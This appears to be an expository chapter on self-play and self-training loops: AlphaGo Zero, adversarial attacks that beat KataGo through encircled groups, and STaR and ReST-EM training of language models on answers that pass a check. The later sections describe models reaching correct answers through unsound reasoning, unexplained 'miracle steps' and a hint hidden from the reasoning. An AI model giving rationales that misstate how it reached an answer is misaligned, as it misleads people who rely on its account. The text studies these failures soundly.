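Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, and N(s,a) is the number of times it has visited the move. P(s,a) is the *prior*, the probability the network gave the move before the search began. The sum under the square root is the total number of visits to all moves in the position. A high prior makes the search more likely to try a move early, and the bonus shrinks as that move is visited more.

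The search then turns its visit counts into probabilities:

π(a) = N(s,a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(s,b)^(1/τ).

The temperature τ controls how strongly the probabilities favor the most visited move. At τ = 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits. When τ is near zero, the most visited move gets nearly all the probability.

AlphaGo Zero plays whole games against itself in this way, and the rules of Go determine the winner. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

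l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖².

The first term compares the predicted value with the actual result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second, the tree-policy loss from Hex, moves the network's probabilities closer to those of the search. The third penalizes large weights.

The verifier in this loop consists of the game's rules, which score the finished game, and the network's own value output, which the search usually uses to evaluate lines of play. For each position, the network trains on the search's final probabilities and the result of the game, but not on the analysis of replies behind those probabilities. In the earlier algebra example, by contrast, the model trained on its written reasoning as well as its answer.

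### One position in numbers

A simplified position with two legal moves shows how a discovery gets into the network's weights. The network gives move A a prior of 0.99 and move B a prior of 0.01, but B is much better. Simulations through B always return a value of 0.6, and those through A always return 0.278, a figure chosen to make the arithmetic work. The example uses c = 1.

An untried move has Q = 0, so B's score is at first just its bonus, which is 0.01 times the square root of the number of simulations so far. After 100 simulations this is 0.1, far below A's score. B's bonus doesn't overtake A's score until about 960 simulations, when it reaches 0.31. The search then tries B, gets a value of 0.6, and spends the remaining 640 of its 1,600 simulations there.

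With τ = 1, the training target for B is 640/1,600 = 0.4, or 40 times its prior. If the network matched the target exactly, the policy part of the loss would fall from 1.85 to 0.67. Training moves the network toward this target gradually, while also fitting it to targets from many other positions.

The target still gives A more weight than B, because the search had used 960 of its 1,600 simulations before it discovered B. If B's prior has risen to 0.4 by the next round, the search tries B on about its third simulation and gives it roughly 1,530 of the 1,600 visits, so B's new target is about 0.96.

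AlphaGo Zero set the temperature τ to 1 for only the first 30 moves of each self-play game, then lowered it almost to zero. If the same setting applied to the training target, as the published formula implies, B's target in the first round would have been zero. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) closely followed DeepMind's training scheme when training on Hex, but they stored plain visit shares as targets throughout. After move 30 they changed only how the program chose its moves.

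### Moves that the search never tries

Since the prior steers the search, a network that underrates a move can prevent the search from correcting the error. If B's prior were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the search would first try B after nearly eight million simulations, so a search of 1,600 would never try it. B's training target would then be zero, and training would push its probability down further. Copying created the same kind of trap in the deceptive-blocks problem.

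AlphaGo Zero reduces the risk by adding noise to the priors in the position where each search starts:

P(s,a) = 0.75 p(a) + 0.25 η(a).

The numbers η(a) are random and add up to 1. They come from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, which usually gives most of the total to a few moves. If B received η = 0.1, its prior would rise from 0.0001 to about 0.025, and the search would try it after about 190 simulations. If the move were bad, the search could still reject it. Over millions of games, the noise leads the search to try different neglected moves.

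The noise applies only to the first move of each search, so the search can still miss a strong reply deeper in the tree. Anthony, Tian and Barber used no noise in Hex because their scoring formula already ensures that the search tries every first move at least once. They did not know whether noise would have helped.

### How much stayed outside the weights

Silver and colleagues ran AlphaGo Zero twice, starting from random play each time. The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. The resulting program won 100 games to 0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The second run used a larger network, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. The team then entered its final player in a tournament at five seconds per move, along with a player that used only the raw network and always chose its most probable move.

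| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | 3,055 |

The raw network came within 89 points of AlphaGo Fan, which used search and ran on 176 graphics processors. Training had therefore put much skill into the weights. Without search, though, AlphaGo Zero's rating fell by 2,130 points. Under the rating formula, a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of games, and the raw network would win only about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

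Some of the knowledge behind the 2,130-point gap is stored in the weights. The search uses the network's value output to evaluate each new position, but the raw player did not use that output. Without the search, the player also cannot evaluate thousands of future positions and compare the results. Whether the network does some look-ahead internally is a separate question.

The apprentice in Hex had matched the search it imitated, but that search was fixed and had no network to guide it. AlphaGo Zero's search improved whenever its network did, so the network was always imitating a stronger player. The search's advantage can shrink during training, however. Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues measured how much tree search added to networks from different stages of one training run on 9x9 Hex. It added 481 points near the start, 244 about halfway through and 171 at the end, though the comparison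 is rough because each figure comes from a separate tournament with its own scale. The small board probably also leaves a well-trained network with fewer mistakes for the search to correct, since other researchers have worked out which side wins 9x9 Hex with perfect play.

AlphaGo Zero's preferred moves changed during training. In the three-day run, it preferred a weak corner move at 10 hours. By 47 hours it most often played a corner sequence common among professionals, and later switched to a new variation. The loop can replace an established preference as long as the search still tries alternatives and finds a better one.

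It also played in a different style from human players. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games, and it predicted 54.3% of professional moves in a test set, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. But the self-taught player beat the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training.

### When a round is an improvement

Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero*, a plain-language account, that each iteration improved the system slightly. The theory behind this comes from policy iteration, an older method that alternates between estimating how good a policy is and using the estimates to find a better one. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy improvement as a change that leaves the expected result at least as good from every position and, unless the policy is already optimal, makes it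 better from at least one.

A simple condition guarantees this. Let Q(s,a) be the exact expected result of playing move a and then following the old policy π. A new policy π′ is an improvement if, in every position,

Σ π′(a|s) Q(s,a) ≥ Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a),

with a strict gain somewhere. To see why, imagine using the new policy for one move and the old one afterwards. By the condition, the result is at least as good as before. The same argument applies to the next move, and to every move until the end of the game. In a two-player game, the guarantee holds for play against the opponent assumed in the values.

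Tree search tends to meet the condition because it sends most of its visits to moves with high values. In AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi, the visit shares are close to a compromise between the search's values and the network's priors. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that they approximate the probabilities y that maximize

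Σ q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(π, y),

where q(a) is the value the search found for a move and KL measures how far y departs from the network's probabilities π. The weight λ shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of simulations. Going from 100 simulations to 1,600 therefore cuts the influence of the prior to about a quarter.

The guarantee requires exact values, and AlphaGo Zero has only estimates. If the network overrates a position, the search can concentrate on moves that lead there, and training then copies the mistake. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that improvement depends on accurate values and notes that these are slow to learn, because each game provides only one independent result but a separate search target for every move. Oren and colleagues propose an update that gives less weight to a move's estimated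 advantage when the estimate is more uncertain. This update improved average performance in several kinds of learning program, including a version of AlphaZero.

A search can also make a policy worse even when every value is correct. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, give an example with three moves. The network's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the true values are 0, 0 and 1. Sampling a move from these probabilities gives an average result of 0.2. A search that uses its only two simulations on the two most probable moves, then picks the better of them, gets 0 because it never tries the only good move. Root noise doesn't fully solve the problem, and it can degrade a policy that was already optimal.

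Their remedy is to draw the candidate moves at random, without repeats, according to the network's probabilities. The move the network alone would play is always among the candidates, and the search replaces it only with one of higher value, so the average result can't get worse if the values are correct. In the three-move example, the good move is among the two candidates 49% of the time, so the average result can rise from 0.2 to as much as 0.49. In training on 9x9 Go, MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that also has to learn the rules, failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the modified version learned with two. With hundreds of simulations, the original method also works well.

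The copying step can lose part of the gain too, since a network rarely reproduces its target perfectly and a change that helps in one position may hurt in another. To guard against this, AlphaGo Zero tested the new network after every 1,000 training steps by playing it against the best one so far for 400 games. The new network started generating the training games only if it won more than 55%. An equally strong network would pass by luck about one time in 50.

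Both networks used search in these test games, so the test selected weights by how well they performed with search, much as Hinton and Nowlan's simulation selected genes by how well organisms did after learning. This makes the test a Baldwinian step in a loop that otherwise relies on write-back. The test can't reveal a weakness that both players share, and self-play can leave such weaknesses in place, as the losses of the later Go program KataGo showed.

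### Learning Go without search

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, tested whether search is the only practical source of better moves in a game as complex as Go by training a program, QZero, without it. QZero's network estimates the value of every legal move, and the program chooses moves at random, favoring those with higher values. After each move, training adjusts that move's estimated value using the network's own evaluation of the next position. If that position is good for the opponent, the move's value goes down. Over many games, information about wins and losses spreads back from the end of the game to the opening.

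QZero still learns by trial and error, but it spreads the trials over many complete games instead of concentrating them on one position. Training failed in all three initial attempts, with the network's outputs collapsing to identical values. Liu and Wang then began training with the actual results of finished games, and all three further attempts succeeded.

After five months of training on seven graphics processors, QZero reached the rank of 5 dan on an online Go platform, playing without search. Liu and Wang estimate that this corresponds to 2,000–2,100 Elo. They describe this as comparable to AlphaGo, but the comparison is with the original AlphaGo's raw network, which plays without search and is rated about 2,200. AlphaGo Zero's raw network is rated some 1,000 points above QZero. QZero shows that a network can learn strong Go without search during training, but not that it can reach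 AlphaGo Zero's level that way. The gap can't be credited to search alone, because AlphaGo Zero had a larger network and far more computing power, and QZero was still improving when its training stopped.

Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, ran a better-controlled comparison. Their program, KLENT, also trains without search. It keeps a policy π and a set of move values Q, and it calculates an improved policy directly:

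π′(a|s) ∝ exp[(Q(s,a) + β log π(a|s)) / (α + β)].

High-valued moves gain probability, β keeps the new policy close to the old one, and α prevents it from settling on a single move too early. The network then trains to imitate π′, as AlphaGo Zero's network imitates its search.

With the experiments' settings, α = 0.03 and β = 0.1, this formula would raise the probability of move B in the two-move example from 0.01 to about 0.26 without any simulation. But the network would already need to estimate B's value as 0.6. It can learn that estimate only from games in which it happened to play B or something similar, whereas a tree search can find the value by searching from the current position.

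Ota and colleagues gave all programs networks of the same design and counted how many game positions each had to simulate during training. Averaged over five board games, KLENT needed 75 million to win half its games against a fixed set of opponents. The best search-based program, the modified AlphaZero of Danihelka and colleagues, needed 300 million. All the programs played these games without search. In a second test, after 800 million simulated positions of training, every player used search during the match:

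| Game | AlphaZero | Modified AlphaZero | KLENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Shogi | 31% | 67% | 63% |
| Gardner Chess | 64% | 70% | 81% |
| 9x9 Go | 7% | 37% | 89% |
| Hex | 8% | 47% | 98% |
| Othello | 51% | 47% | 55% |
| Average win rate | 32.2% | 53.6% | 77.2% |

KLENT's advantage was largest in 9x9 Go and Hex, where players have many legal moves and searching takes the most simulations. In 19x19 Go, it learned about as efficiently as AlphaZero.

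These results weaken the case that training needs tree search, at least with limited computing power. The network still needs a better policy to imitate, since KLENT computes one and distills it into the network. Ota and colleagues also caution that search-based training may do better when thousands of processors are available. In loops that use search, its quality matters. When Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues trained Hex networks with three search methods of different strength, stronger searches produced stronger raw networks, and the differences grew over successive rounds.

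## A flaw that self-play left in place: KataGo and encircled groups

KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019, learns through much the same loop as AlphaGo Zero and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to find weaknesses in KataGo. They found a weakness that a person with a few months' experience of Go could avoid.

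Their attacker also combines a network with tree search, but it plays its training games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game to the strongest version, so the researchers started it against an early version playing without search. Each time it won often enough, they switched its opponent to a later version or one that searched more.

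The first attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. The researchers blocked this with a hard-coded rule and trained another attacker with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new attacker beat KataGo in a different way, but it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice level, in more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server.

### A ring of stones

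In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling the last of its liberties, the empty points next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a group that forms a closed loop, then surrounds the loop.

A made-up position on a 7×7 board shows the danger. In the middle row, White has stones on the third and fifth points, and the point between them is empty. Twelve black stones form a closed ring around these three points, and white stones fill every point that touches the ring from outside. The ring's only liberty is the empty point. If Black plays there, it captures both white stones and gains two separate holes. White can't fill both holes at once, so the ring is permanently safe. But if Black thinks the ring is already safe and plays elsewhere, White can play on the empty point and capture all twelve black stones.

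In real games the rings are larger and the attack takes longer. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyzed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. On move 20 the attacker began a small group that looked dead, and KataGo's stones formed a ring around it. From move 74 the attacker slowly surrounded that ring. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move at any time before move 189. In games like this, KataGo's estimate usually stays above 99% until late, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

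People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the game records and, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program then on the server. The researcher also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

### How much search helps

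Wang and colleagues varied how many simulations KataGo ran before each move:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

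The researchers also took ten positions from games that an earlier attacker had won, each at the last point where KataGo could still have won. With 1,600 simulations, KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten. With 500,000, it found a winning move in eight. But in five positions from games that the final attacker had won when KataGo used a million simulations, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion.

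The final attacker had trained against versions of KataGo that searched more, and it set deeper traps. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with 10 million simulations, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 in wins against KataGo with 1,600 simulations. Depth matters because if the search stops a line of play before the capture, the network can still rate the ring as safe, and the search relies on that wrong rating.

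### Why self-play didn't correct the mistake

Summed over positions, the part of the loss that compares the network's estimate v with the game's result z is

Σ d(s) · (z − v(s))²,

where d(s) is the share of training positions that are s. If self-play never reaches a position, d(s) is zero and the loss puts no direct pressure on the estimate. The network's judgment there depends on what it learned from other positions. Rings are very uncommon in normal play.

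Self-play can leave the flaw in place even when a ring forms, because both sides use the same network. If Black overrates the ring's safety, White probably does too. White then plays elsewhere, the ring survives, and the result appears to confirm that it was safe. The rules of Go score every finished game correctly, but this can reveal the mistake only if the program plays games in which White captures the ring.

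Random exploration is unlikely to expose the error, because surrounding a ring takes many moves that achieve little until the last one. If an attack needed ten unusual moves and the program chose each with a probability of 1%, the full sequence would occur once in 10²⁰ attempts. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms likewise gained nothing from partial success. The attacker could learn more easily because it started against weak versions of KataGo. It first learned to capture large groups that were usually not rings, switched mainly to rings about halfway through training, and learned only near the end to beat KataGo playing with search.

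In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence that self-play can leave the flaw in place. They trained two new networks from scratch by self-play and tested versions from different stages against the attackers. The weakness appeared early, and the networks became more vulnerable to the attack as they became stronger at ordinary Go.

### What is known about the cause

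The ring shape itself misleads KataGo. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. The difference opened the ring but didn't change the best move or which groups were safe. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The network's internal activity also differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26, and later training on rings changed the same channels. The researchers caution that the error may start in an earlier layer.

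David Wu hypothesizes that the network passes information about liberties around the ring without detecting when that information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. This fits the behavior, but nobody has confirmed it.

Wu also suggested that the flaw might come from convolutional networks, which most Go programs use. These networks combine information from small neighborhoods of the board and might learn a local rule that fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With 65,536 simulations per move, it played at about the level of a top professional, yet an attacker adapted to it won 78% of games. The transformer also misjudged a ring that the researchers built by hand on an 11×11 board, so large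 distances do not fully explain the flaw.

Since convolution is not the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining explanation, though they allow that the problem could lie in deep learning more generally. They argue that a program has little reason to explore when its only opponent has the same strength and reasoning.

But a network can have this weakness without self-play. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained a convolutional network and one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers on a million games between strong human players. On 24 of the original attacker's recorded games, they measured an attack probability of 70% for the convolutional network and 24% for the mixed one, so the network's design makes some difference. The convolutional result also suggests that the shortage of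 rings in the training data may matter more than self-play itself, since rings are rare in human games too.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that about 0.08% of self-play games started from positions with rings. Wu had spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against KataGo with 1,600 simulations. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired KataGo. The attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations and 17.5% when it used 100,000. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

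Tseng and colleagues kept training new attackers as Wu added more positions. They also ran a nine-round arms race. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. For each repaired version, the table gives the results of the strongest attacker they trained against it. The last column compares the total computing power used to train the attacker with that used to train the version it faced.

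| Version of KataGo | Attacker's wins at 4,096 simulations | Attacker's wins at 65,536 simulations | Attacker's training as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, a year of training on rings | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024, with more attack positions | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 59% | 42% | 26% |

All three attackers used rings. The researchers adapted an existing attacker to the May 2024 version in 293 GPU-days, about 0.7% of the computing time used to train that version. They also found a "gift" attack that doesn't involve a ring. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations, but was less effective when KataGo searched more.

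The repairs worked against the attacks they targeted. After Wu added positions from the gift attack, that attack won none of 200 games at 512 simulations. In the arms race, each new version of KataGo usually beat all earlier attackers as long as it used at least a little search. But what it learned about one kind of ring didn't carry over reliably to others. To people, the variants are nearly the same, and an amateur can defend against them almost every time by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring is lost.

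Over the nine rounds, training the attackers to find new attacks also took about 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders to fix known ones. The repairs weakened ordinary play somewhat. The final defender was still superhuman, but it lost about two thirds of its games against the 2022 version of KataGo when both used 4,096 simulations.

These results leave open whether a much larger set of attacks would be enough. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks more efficiently, or training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy.

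### Starting games from other positions

Wu's repair required someone to know which positions were missing. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* proposes Go-Exploit, a method that widens the range of positions without that knowledge. Standard AlphaZero begins every self-play game from the opening position and chooses moves at random only near the start, so it explores little of the later game. Go-Exploit starts some games from the opening position and others from positions drawn at random from an archive. One version fills the archive with positions from past games, and another with positions from the search tree, including some that no game reached. The program makes its random choices after the new starting point, so it explores later parts of the game as well.

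In 9x9 Go, four versions of Go-Exploit won 75% to 80% of games against standard AlphaZero a third of the way through training, and 64% to 67% at the end. Their value estimates were also more accurate. On positions from complete games, the average squared error was 0.293 for AlphaZero and 0.214 to 0.241 for the Go-Exploit versions, even though AlphaZero had trained only on complete games. On positions that appeared in search, it was 0.244 for AlphaZero and 0.165 to 0.179 for the Go-Exploit versions.

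Wider coverage probably accounts for only part of this gain. Games that start partway through are shorter, so Go-Exploit finished about twice as many games per training step and had more independent results to learn from.

The experiments didn't test Go-Exploit against an attacker, and there is reason to doubt that it would find rings by itself. Its archive contains only positions from the program's own games and searches. Archiving search positions should help more than archiving game positions, because a search considers moves that the program wouldn't play. But both players still use the same network, so both may misjudge a ring even when a game starts from one. KataGo already varied its starting positions in a similar way, as *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes. It started some games after a few random moves and others from slightly altered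 versions of past positions, but the flaw survived.

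## Self-taught reasoning: training on answers that came out right

An answer key can check the answer to a mathematics or quiz question, just as the rules of Go decide the winner of every finished game. But flawed reasoning can pass this check by reaching the right answer, as in the earlier algebra example. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built a training loop on this kind of check in *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), inspired partly by Expert Iteration.

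They started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, and thousands of questions that came with correct answers but no worked reasoning. One round runs as follows:

1. The researchers give the model a prompt with about ten worked examples, followed by a training question. The model imitates the examples, writing a rationale (a short chain of thought) and then an answer.
2. They compare the answer with the key and discard the attempt if it is wrong.
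3. They fine-tune the original GPT-J on the attempts that remain. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text.
4. The new model attempts the questions again, and the process repeats until accuracy stops improving.

In the third step, Zelikman and colleagues always restart training from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting. The previous round's model generates the new training data and is then discarded, so all progress passes from one round to the next as text. This is closer to human culture, Pope's preferred comparison, than to genetic inheritance, because every generation starts with the same weights and learns from text the last one produced.

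### A reward of 0 or 1

The loop approximately maximizes the expected number of questions the model gets right,

J = Σ E[1(ŷ = y)],

where the sum runs over the training questions. For each question x, the model produces a rationale r̂ and an answer ŷ. The indicator 1(ŷ = y) is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is

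∇J = Σ E[1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r̂ | x)].

This follows from writing the expectation as a sum over all possible outputs, each multiplied by its probability p, and using the identity ∇p = p ∇ log p. The second factor, ∇ log p, is the change in the model's weights that would make that output more likely. The first factor keeps this change if the answer is right and multiplies it by zero if it is wrong. Discarding wrong attempts and training on the rest therefore amounts to giving each attempt a reward of 0 or 1. A wrong attempt has no direct effect, and becomes less likely only because the right ones take up more of the total probability.

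STaR departs from this formula by taking many training steps on each batch of attempts and by making only one attempt per question, always choosing the most probable next word. This single attempt makes the search very narrow. If the model fails a question, it tries again only in the next round, when training on other questions may have improved it enough to succeed.

### Showing the model the answer

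If the model keeps failing a question, that question never enters the training data, and eventually the model stops solving additional questions. Zelikman and colleagues address this with *rationalization*, in which they mark the correct choice in the prompt and ask the model for a rationale that leads to it. If the model then gives the right answer, they remove the mark and add the rationale to the training data, as if the model had found it unaided.

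Bayes' rule shows why this can replace a long search. An ideal reasoner who knew the answer y would produce each rationale with probability

p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) / p(y | x).

Suppose the model reaches the right answer once in 1,000 tries, and a certain rationale always leads to it. Showing the model the answer would make that rationale 1,000 times more likely. A real model given an answer marked as correct only approximates this. The formula also raises the probability of any rationale that always reaches the right answer, whether or not its steps are valid.

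Like the heat shock in Waddington's experiment, the marked answer brings out something that the researchers want to see without such help. Waddington had to wait for selection to concentrate the right genes, whereas training copies the prompted text into the weights. The test questions have no marked answers, so the test scores already measure what remains without them.

The effect was clearest in addition. Even with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J could add two-digit numbers less than 1% of the time. After one round with rationalization, it got 32% right. Without rationalization, the model had to become good at adding numbers of one length before it made progress on the next length.

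*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) suggests that removing the hint from the training prompt matters. It compares two ways of training on mathematics problems with worked rationales as hints. A model that always had the hint during training scored 95.2% with a hint at test time and 33.6% without one. A model that received hints only after it had failed scored 93.8% and 38.4%. The second method left slightly more of the skill in the weights, but both models lost most of their accuracy without the hint.

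### What the loop achieved

After 16 rounds, STaR added numbers of up to five digits with 89.5% accuracy. GPT-J reached 76.3% when trained on 10,000 examples without rationales. Zelikman and colleagues later added longer numbers to the training data, and the model solved many sums with nine or ten digits, though it had seen none that long in training.

They also used CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five choices each:

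| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-J with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% |
| GPT-J trained on answers only | 60.0% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% |
| GPT-3, about 30 times larger, trained on answers only | 73.0% |

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the gains were smaller in absolute terms. Accuracy rose from 3.1% with worked examples to 10.1% with STaR alone and 10.7% with rationalization added. Rationalization made little difference and supplied solutions for only 0.5% of the training problems.

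GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not begin to improve even on addition. Filtering for correct answers can't help a model that produces almost none, just as learning couldn't help Hinton and Nowlan's organisms with a single wrong gene. Zelikman and colleagues conclude that the first round needs a model that already does better than chance.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

One CommonsenseQA item says that a squirrel ran up to its home and asks where a small dog is likely to be barking. The model wrote, "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree". The answer is right, so the rationale passes the filter, and the model trains on it just as it would on a sound argument.

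Such cases could be common when questions have few possible answers. Suppose a model can reason its way to the answer on 40% of five-choice questions and guesses on the rest, writing a rationale for each guess. It guesses right on a fifth of the other 60%, which is 12% of all questions. So 52% of its attempts pass, and 23% of those (12/52) are guesses. Guesses would make up 43% of the kept attempts with two choices per question, but only about 0.15% with 1,000 possible answers.

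More sampling can increase the share of lucky guesses in the training data. If the model tries each question ten times and the loop keeps one correct attempt per question, the model will guess right at least once on 89% of the questions it can't solve. Guesses then make up 57% of the training data. When Zelikman and colleagues tried more varied sampling instead of rationalization, it produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and in arithmetic the written working became nonsensical.

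Rationalization has a similar problem. In some experiments the researchers left hints in part of the training data to keep the model from forgetting how to use them. The model then learned that the hinted answer is always correct. When asked where Billy waited for his wife to arrive from France, it argued for the airport but answered "train station", the choice marked in the prompt. Zelikman and colleagues also warn that the loop will amplify any social bias that helps predict the answers in the dataset.

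There is some evidence that the rationales improved despite all this. Twenty crowdworkers compared rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training, and they were 30% more likely to rank the one from after training higher. They also preferred the model's rationales to human-written ones, but some of the human-written ones were poor, such as "This word was most relevant".

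Besides guessing, a model can reach a right answer through invalid reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a 4-billion-weight model trained on competition mathematics with a reward for the final answer only. Human annotators sorted its solutions with correct answers but unsound reasoning into six types. In one type, the model divides by x without checking that x isn't zero, but the answer happens to be right. In another, it tests a few cases and concludes that a general rule holds. In a "miracle step", the correct result appears abruptly after reasoning that doesn't lead to it. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports similar jumps and unjustified assumptions in other models.

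Many of these problems have answers that are hard to guess, so Mang and colleagues suspected that the model had memorized them. They had the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types. These problems may have been in the model's training data, so it could reproduce the answer even when its derivation failed. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

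Stronger models reached correct answers through unsound reasoning less often. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning. On these, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct solutions were also unsound, compared with 12 of 25 for o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model.

They then replaced the answer check with a second model that graded the whole solution against criteria specific to each problem. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, the chance of finding at least one correct and sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria and judged the results, which could favor the new method, though a comparison with human judgments showed no such bias.

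### ReST-EM: many samples per question

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, applied a similar loop to PaLM 2, a family of much larger Google models. They trained on MATH, a set of 7,500 competition problems, and on 2,342 introductory programming problems from a collection called APPS, where software tests served as the verifier. Their method, ReST-EM, alternates between two steps:

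- **Generate.** The model writes 32 solutions to each mathematics problem or 64 to each programming problem. The filter keeps the correct ones, up to ten per problem, so that easy problems don't dominate.
- **Improve.** The original model trains on the solutions that passed.

The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, an established statistical method that alternates between two similar steps. In the first, the target probability of each solution y is

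q(y | x) ∝ r(x, y) · p(y | x),

where the reward r is 0 or 1. The second step fits the model to this target. Suppose a model writes one correct solution 3% of the time, another 1% of the time, and wrong solutions otherwise. The target gives the two correct solutions 75% and 25%. The filter thus removes the wrong solutions but keeps the model's own preference among the correct ones, including a preference for a flawed solution that happens to pass.

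If the model carried out both steps exactly, a lower bound on its performance on the training problems would never fall. This guarantee doesn't extend to new problems. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily, but most of the gain on the MATH test came in the first round. On APPS, the second round made test results worse. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has about a third as many problems as MATH.

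Further rounds still helped somewhat in mathematics. The largest model scored 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, while a single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%. Its *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, also improved for every k tested, with the largest gain usually at k = 1.

The model's own solutions made better training data than human-written ones, even when the researchers used one solution per question from each source. They think this is because the model's solutions are closer to what it would naturally write. Continuing from the previous round's model instead of restarting from the original worked about as well on APPS, but led to clearly worse results on a separate programming test.

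Singh and colleagues dropped rationalization after early experiments because it produced many more solutions that reached the correct answer through incorrect reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues, however, had preferred rationalization to varied sampling. The difference may come from the models and tasks. PaLM 2 could often find a real solution in 32 attempts, and incorrect reasoning seldom reaches the answer to a competition problem by luck. GPT-J was weak enough that extra samples on a five-choice question would have added many lucky guesses.

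### Reasoning written with the answer in view

Later researchers have continued to use rationalization. *SkillFactory* (2025) describes a training method that gives a model the answer as a hint when a question is too difficult for it, tells it never to mention the hint, and discards any output containing the word "hint".

Such instructions may hide the answer's influence without reducing it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much a visible answer reduces a model's uncertainty about each next word of its reasoning. When they told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, fewer words from the answer appeared in the reasoning. But the reduction in uncertainty grew from 47.5 to 52.5 on their scale, which means the answer steered the text more strongly. They suggest that a model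 has to keep track of an answer to avoid mentioning it.

Peng and colleagues also trained smaller models on reasoning that a larger model had written while seeing the answer. Qwen3-8B's score on the 2025 AIME competition fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. They blame the reasoning's confidence and directness, which came from the larger model already knowing the answer. When the larger model first wrote an abstract outline of the steps, the score after training was 40.0%, and a further refinement raised it to 44.2%.

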